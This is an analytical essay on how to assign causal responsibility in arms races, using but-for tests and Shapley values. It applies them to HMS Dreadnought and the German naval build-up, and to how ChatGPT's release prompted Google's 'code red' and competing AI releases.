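Journalists can often document a change of course, because emergency meetings and reassigned teams involve many people, some of whom talk. The other premises concern private plans or events that never happened, so public dates help little with them. Even a Granger test on a long series of dates and budgets can show only that one side's moves help to forecast the other's.

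Some complaints need fewer premises. A complaint that a rival cut its safety tests short, for example, does not require a change of pace.

### But-for causes and overdetermination

A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have happened, or would have happened later or on a smaller scale. The but-for test gives odd results when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that several events were each enough to produce it. Suppose two fires reach a house at the same moment, and either alone would have destroyed it. Neither fire is a but-for cause, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway, even though the fires clearly did destroy it.

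If two fires would each burn down a house and one arrives an hour before the other, the first is a but-for cause of the house burning an hour sooner. Releases by closely matched AI developers are more like this case, so the important question is how much later another release would have had the same effect.

The answer also depends on the outcome in question. A release might be a but-for cause of a rival launching its chatbot in February instead of May, but have no effect on whether the rival ever builds one. In Richardson's runaway race, a single jump brings the whole build-up forward by a fixed time, so a release only makes any later level of capability arrive sooner.

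### The regress of first moves

Each party to a race tends to trace its start to someone else's action. Google began its emergency effort on chatbots in response to ChatGPT. OpenAI reportedly rushed ChatGPT because it expected a rival to release a chatbot. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei said that Anthropic waited to release a chatbot until "someone else did", then felt free to release its own because the race had already begun.

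Barrington Hills Observer's *The Race to Dominate A.I* (2023) traces the sequence much further back, to quarrels among the founders of the leading AI companies. Those who said they were most worried about AI were also among the most determined to build it, because they trusted only themselves to do it safely. Each time they split up, they founded another company that competed with the existing ones.

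These accounts could all be true. They start at different points, and the starting point determines whose act counts as a provocation and whose as a response.

One way to stop the regress is to look for a move that its maker would have made whatever the rivals did. This is hard to establish because parties also react to moves they only expect. Such a move may also be small compared with the reactions that followed. Another way is to look for a break in a settled pattern, such as when a navy that has started three ships a year for a decade starts four. Such a break is easier to date than a beginning, but its date does not show what caused it.

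### Whether anybody is at fault

Writers who use Richardson's equations often conclude that no country is at fault once a race has started, because the escalation comes from how the two sides interact and not from either side's aggression.

The algebra supports part of this. In the earlier runaway example, each reaction coefficient is 1.2, so kl is 1.44, which exceeds the ab value of 1. If X alone lowered its reaction coefficient to 0.8, kl would fall to 0.96 and the race would eventually settle, though at the high levels of 45 units for X and 55 for Y. Y could have stopped the race from running away in the same way, so the runaway required strong reactions from both sides.

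But this is a better argument for blaming both sides than for blaming neither. Either side could have prevented the runaway by reacting less, so each side's strong reaction passes the but-for test. As Fearon objected, the equations leave no room for choice, but governments and companies do choose how to react, and they may choose badly.

Some parties also have aggressive aims from the start. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, argued that hostility between the two political systems drove the Soviet-American competition. He argued that Soviet weapons programmes ran largely on their own inertia, because Soviet industry worked to five-year plans and could not adjust quickly to each American decision. He also thought the Soviet Union was an insecure empire that had to keep expanding to protect what it already held. On this view, it is a mistake to blame a particular American missile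 for a Soviet build-up, because the Soviets would have built anyway.

Gray's example was the MX, an American missile that President Carter planned to move among thousands of shelters. The CIA had allegedly predicted that the Soviets would respond with well over 20,000 warheads. Gray objected that this figure came from reasoning about what the Soviets ought to do, not from evidence about them. He concluded that officials could not sensibly support or oppose a weapon by claiming to know the Soviet response.

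He admitted, however, that there was almost no direct evidence of Soviet motives, so he too had to argue by inference. He described the United States differently, as a country that increased its defence effort sharply after shocks such as the invasions of South Korea in 1950 and Afghanistan in 1979, and then coasted until the next one. If that is right, a single event can explain an American escalation even though it would not explain a Soviet one, so attribution depends on who is reacting as well as on the event.

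### Dividing 24 months between two releases

Estimates of how much escalation a single release caused can vary greatly even when all the facts are known. In a hypothetical case, developer A releases a model, and a rival immediately speeds up its research. The speed-up lasts 24 months, until a new law ends it. Without A's release, a release by developer B would have set off the same speed-up three months later, and the law would have ended it on the same date. A's release therefore accounts for 24 months of faster research if the whole speed-up is attributed to it, but only three months if the measure is how much longer the speed-up lasted because of it.

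Without A's release, the rival would have sped up its research for 21 months instead of 24, so A's but-for effect is 3 months. B's is zero, because A's release had already triggered the speed-up. The two effects add up to 3 months, so by this test neither release caused the other 21 months of faster research.

Another method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group produces together. If the parties join the group one at a time, each party's share is the amount it adds to the total when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining.

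A and B can come in two orders. If A comes first, it adds 24 months and B adds nothing. If B comes first, it adds 21 months and A adds the remaining 3. A's share is therefore (24 + 3)/2, or 13.5 months, and B's is (0 + 21)/2, or 10.5 months, for a total of 24.

The Shapley value can also include the rival that sped up, since the speed-up would not have happened without its reaction. There are then six possible orders of the three players, and the rival gets the largest share.

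| Rule | A | B | Rival that sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it to the release that set it off | 24 | 0 | – |
| But-for effect | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| Shapley value, A and B only | 13.5 | 10.5 | – |
| Shapley value, including the rival | 5 | 3.5 | 15.5 |

Every row describes the same history. The rule chosen decides whether A is responsible for 3 months, 24, or something in between.

The but-for figure is the natural one for A to use when deciding whether to release, because it measures the difference A's decision makes. But if both developers reason this way, each can tell itself that the other would have released anyway, even though together they could have prevented all 24 months. The Shapley value avoids this problem and suits a different purpose, such as dividing the cost of repairing the damage.

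One drawback of the Shapley value is that it assigns B 10.5 months for a release that had no effect on what actually happened. Another is that A's share depends on who else was about to act. If a third developer would have set off the speed-up at month 6, A's share falls to 10.5 months, B's falls to 7.5, and the third developer gets 6, even though A's actions and its but-for effect of 3 months are unchanged.

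Real developers don't know when B would have released, or whether its release would have had any effect. Suppose there is an 80% chance that B would have set off the speed-up at month 3, and a 20% chance that nothing would have. A's expected but-for effect is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 24 = 7.2 months, more than double the 3 months it would be if B were certain to set off the speed-up.

### HMS Dreadnought and the German navy

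The British battleship HMS Dreadnought is one of the best-known single moves in any arms race. Britain launched it in February 1906 and commissioned it that December. It carried ten 12-inch guns when a typical battleship had four, and its turbine engines let it sustain almost 21 knots. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), it made every other battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Critics accused Sir John Fisher, the admiral behind the design, of throwing away a large British lead.

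*Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) reports that Germany added ships of the new type to its programme in 1906 but kept to its rate of three large ships a year. In 1908 it raised the rate to four. The German naval budget rose from £13.9 million to £17 million, after a decade in which it had usually grown by about £1 million a year, according to *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* (Sondhaus).

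It is harder to show that Germany would not have built more without Dreadnought. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, had been building against Britain since the navy law of 1898, which provided for 19 battleships. A second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. He wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, which he thought would have a real chance in a defensive war and would force Britain to treat Germany as an equal. He asked for the ships in stages to avoid offending the German parliament and provoking the British, so more navy laws were likely whatever ships Britain launched.

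British restraint may also have played a part. Britain funded four large warships in 1905–6, then cut back to three a year after the Liberals won an election in which many of them had promised to spend less on arms. Sondhaus thinks British complacency enabled Tirpitz to propose his 1908 law. Britain planned a further cut, to two ships, just after Germany published that law. Germany was thus speeding up its naval building while Britain slowed down, the opposite of what we would expect if Germany were simply reacting to British building.

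The 1908 law also makes it hard to distinguish a faster pace of building from a change in timing. It called for four ships a year for four years and then two a year for six, or 28 ships in ten years. Three a year would have produced 30, so the schedule had Germany building ships sooner without building more of them. But Tirpitz intended to add ships in the last six years through another law, so the scheduled slowdown was only partly real.

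The weakest premise is that no other move would soon have had the same effect. The Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had publicized the idea of an "all big gun" battleship in 1903, and the British knew that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning such ships. Fisher built Dreadnought to get ahead of them. The United States began building two such ships in December 1906, ten months after Dreadnought's launch, and finished them in early 1910, about three years after Britain finished Dreadnought.

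If Britain had held back, Germany would have faced a foreign ship of this kind about one year later if it reacted to the start of construction, or about three years later if it reacted to the finished ship. It might have reacted less strongly to American ships, since it was measuring itself against Britain. Germany might also have built such a ship first.

The change of ship type did last. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 battleships and battlecruisers of the new kind and Germany had 17, according to 1914-1918-Online. But Dreadnought at first delayed the Germans, who were slow to produce similar designs. When Britain already had nine of the new ships finished or under construction, Germany had four.

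The strongest case against Dreadnought is that it wiped out a British lead that Germany could not have overcome for many years. Germany could now compete from an almost level start, and two years later it increased its building rate for the first time in a decade. The best defence is that Germany had chosen to compete with Britain eight years before the launch, and that other navies were about to build the same sort of ship. Dreadnought seems to me to have changed the form of a race that had already begun. It brought forward a contest in much more expensive ships by perhaps one to three years.

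The British escalation of 1909 had a separate, more recent cause. Bönker finds that British naval policy focused mainly on other threats, especially France and Russia, until well after 1906. The German laws of 1906 and 1908 changed that, as did Japan's destruction of the Russian fleet. In January 1909 the British foreign secretary presented projections of at least 13 large German ships by 1912, and as many as 21 if German shipyards worked at full capacity. Some of the alarm came from reports that Germany had secretly started building ships early, although it had done so with only one ship, by a month.

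Britain responded with a massive building programme. Blaming Dreadnought for that programme leaves out Tirpitz's laws, the British cuts and a mistaken estimate, which all came between the two. Historians still disagree about how much the rivalry mattered. Those who study German policy tend to stress how serious the German challenge was, while many historians of the Royal Navy now play down its influence on British decisions.

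### How Google responded to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google changed course within weeks. The reporters Grant and Metz wrote that December that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, had upended the work of many groups. Google reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to develop and release AI products before its conference in May.

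Pichai also called in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. Quartz later noted that Google had reportedly given one team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

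Some of these plans were probably older than ChatGPT. Less than two weeks after its launch, a panel of Google executives reviewed products that Google expected to show in May, including an image generator and the third version of an app for trying out AI prototypes. Google could not have planned all of these from nothing in that time.

The code red itself is much harder to imagine without ChatGPT. Google already had LaMDA, a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT, but had let only a small number of people use it. According to Grant and Metz, Google was reluctant to release it more widely partly because chatbots mixed fact with fiction and could produce hateful language, which might damage the company's brand. A chatbot that answered questions directly would also give people less reason to click on advertisements, which brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue.

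All of those reasons still applied after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but waiting seemed riskier because ChatGPT gained a million users in five days. The small companies You.com and Perplexity were already offering search through a chatbot by January 2023, but reports of Google's alarm centred on ChatGPT. Google already had the technology, so this suggests it was reacting to evidence of public demand.

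Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023 is a weaker example of an escalation caused by ChatGPT. Quartz lists it among ChatGPT's consequences, but Microsoft had first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and the press reported in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, that the two companies were discussing more money. ChatGPT may have increased the sum or sped up the deal.

### Whether Google changed its pace

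Bard is good evidence of a timing reaction. It ran on LaMDA, which Google had already developed. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that Google had hesitated because it did not think the system was ready to be a product. According to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*, reports had pointed to a launch in May, but nobody outside Google knew whether it had originally planned a February date.

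In 2025, Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). This fits the reports about May. Pichai had an interest in suggesting that Google was only slightly behind, but he was also one of the few people who knew its plans.

AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment", a claim about releases rather than the speed of research.

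The evidence on pace is mixed. Google merged its two main AI research groups in April 2023 and introduced its Gemini models that December. It had also moved researchers onto AI products, which could have sped up some research and slowed the rest. Alphabet cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, so the company was not expanding overall. Its capital spending barely changed in the first full year after ChatGPT's release, from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023.

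Alphabet's large increases in capital spending came later. It spent $52.5 billion in 2024 and planned to spend $75 billion in 2025. Data centres take a long time to plan and build, so the increase could be a delayed reaction to ChatGPT. By 2024, however, Alphabet also had paying customers for AI and several strong competitors. The increase clearly lasted, but ChatGPT can explain less of it as time passes.

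### What would have happened without ChatGPT

The technology behind ChatGPT predated its release, which supports the case for replaceability. OpenAI had finished training the underlying GPT-3.5-series model in early 2022 and had the stronger GPT-4 by August. Anthropic had Claude, and Amodei said that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful such models were. If OpenAI did fear a rival chatbot, as reported, then its managers thought somebody else was about to release one.

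Other releases followed quickly. Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, and GPT-4 and Claude both came out on 14 March. If any of these would have alarmed Google as much as ChatGPT did, ChatGPT brought the code red forward by ten weeks to three and a half months, which is close to the three months in the worked example.

These dates may be too early, though, because ChatGPT's success could have hurried all three releases. Anthropic said that it released Claude only after others had moved. The substitutes might also have made less of an impression. Earlier chatbots had not set off anything similar, and Fortune described ChatGPT as unlike any of them because it could hold long conversations and write almost anything a user asked for. ChatGPT was free and simple, so it reached people who would never have tried a developer's programming tools. Bing's chatbot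 was part of a search engine that few people used, so Google might have treated it as a smaller problem.

Amodei similarly estimated that "probably the world gained a few months" because Anthropic had held Claude back. The estimate is flattering to Anthropic, and it assumes that an early Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did. That assumption implies that ChatGPT was replaceable, and if it is wrong, Anthropic's restraint gained the world less time than he thought.

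The effect of a single move also depends on whether the escalation is attributed to ChatGPT or to OpenAI. OpenAI also made GPT-4 and supplied the technology for Bing's chatbot, two of the three substitutes. Holding back ChatGPT alone might have delayed the escalation by three months. If OpenAI had held back everything, the delay would probably have been longer, because Anthropic, Google or another developer would have had to move first.

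The best argument for attributing the escalation to ChatGPT is that Google had the technology, had good commercial reasons not to release it, and did so only after a rival proved that the public wanted it. Another product might not have proved this so dramatically. As in the earlier calculation, even a modest chance that nothing else would have done so adds several months to ChatGPT's expected effect.

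On the other side, several companies had models of similar strength, and at least three chatbots appeared within four months. The effects that outsiders can connect directly to ChatGPT are mostly changes in release dates. I find this account more convincing for the race as a whole. ChatGPT probably brought Google's chatbot forward by about three months and may have brought Google's later build-up forward by a similar time or somewhat more, but the build-up was likely to happen anyway.

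The effect on safety standards depends less on these estimates. Google's plans for 2023 set a lower bar for some products, for which it would try to "curb" hateful or false output rather than prevent it. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and her co-authors wrote of the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, which reported that Sam Altman was displeased. Their paper, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how governments and companies can show their intentions through actions they could not reverse without a loss. It praised Anthropic for delaying its own release.

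Without ChatGPT, Google may well not have lowered its standard for AI releases. The change also depended on Google's own decision, since it could have hurried Bard and kept the old standard for everything else.
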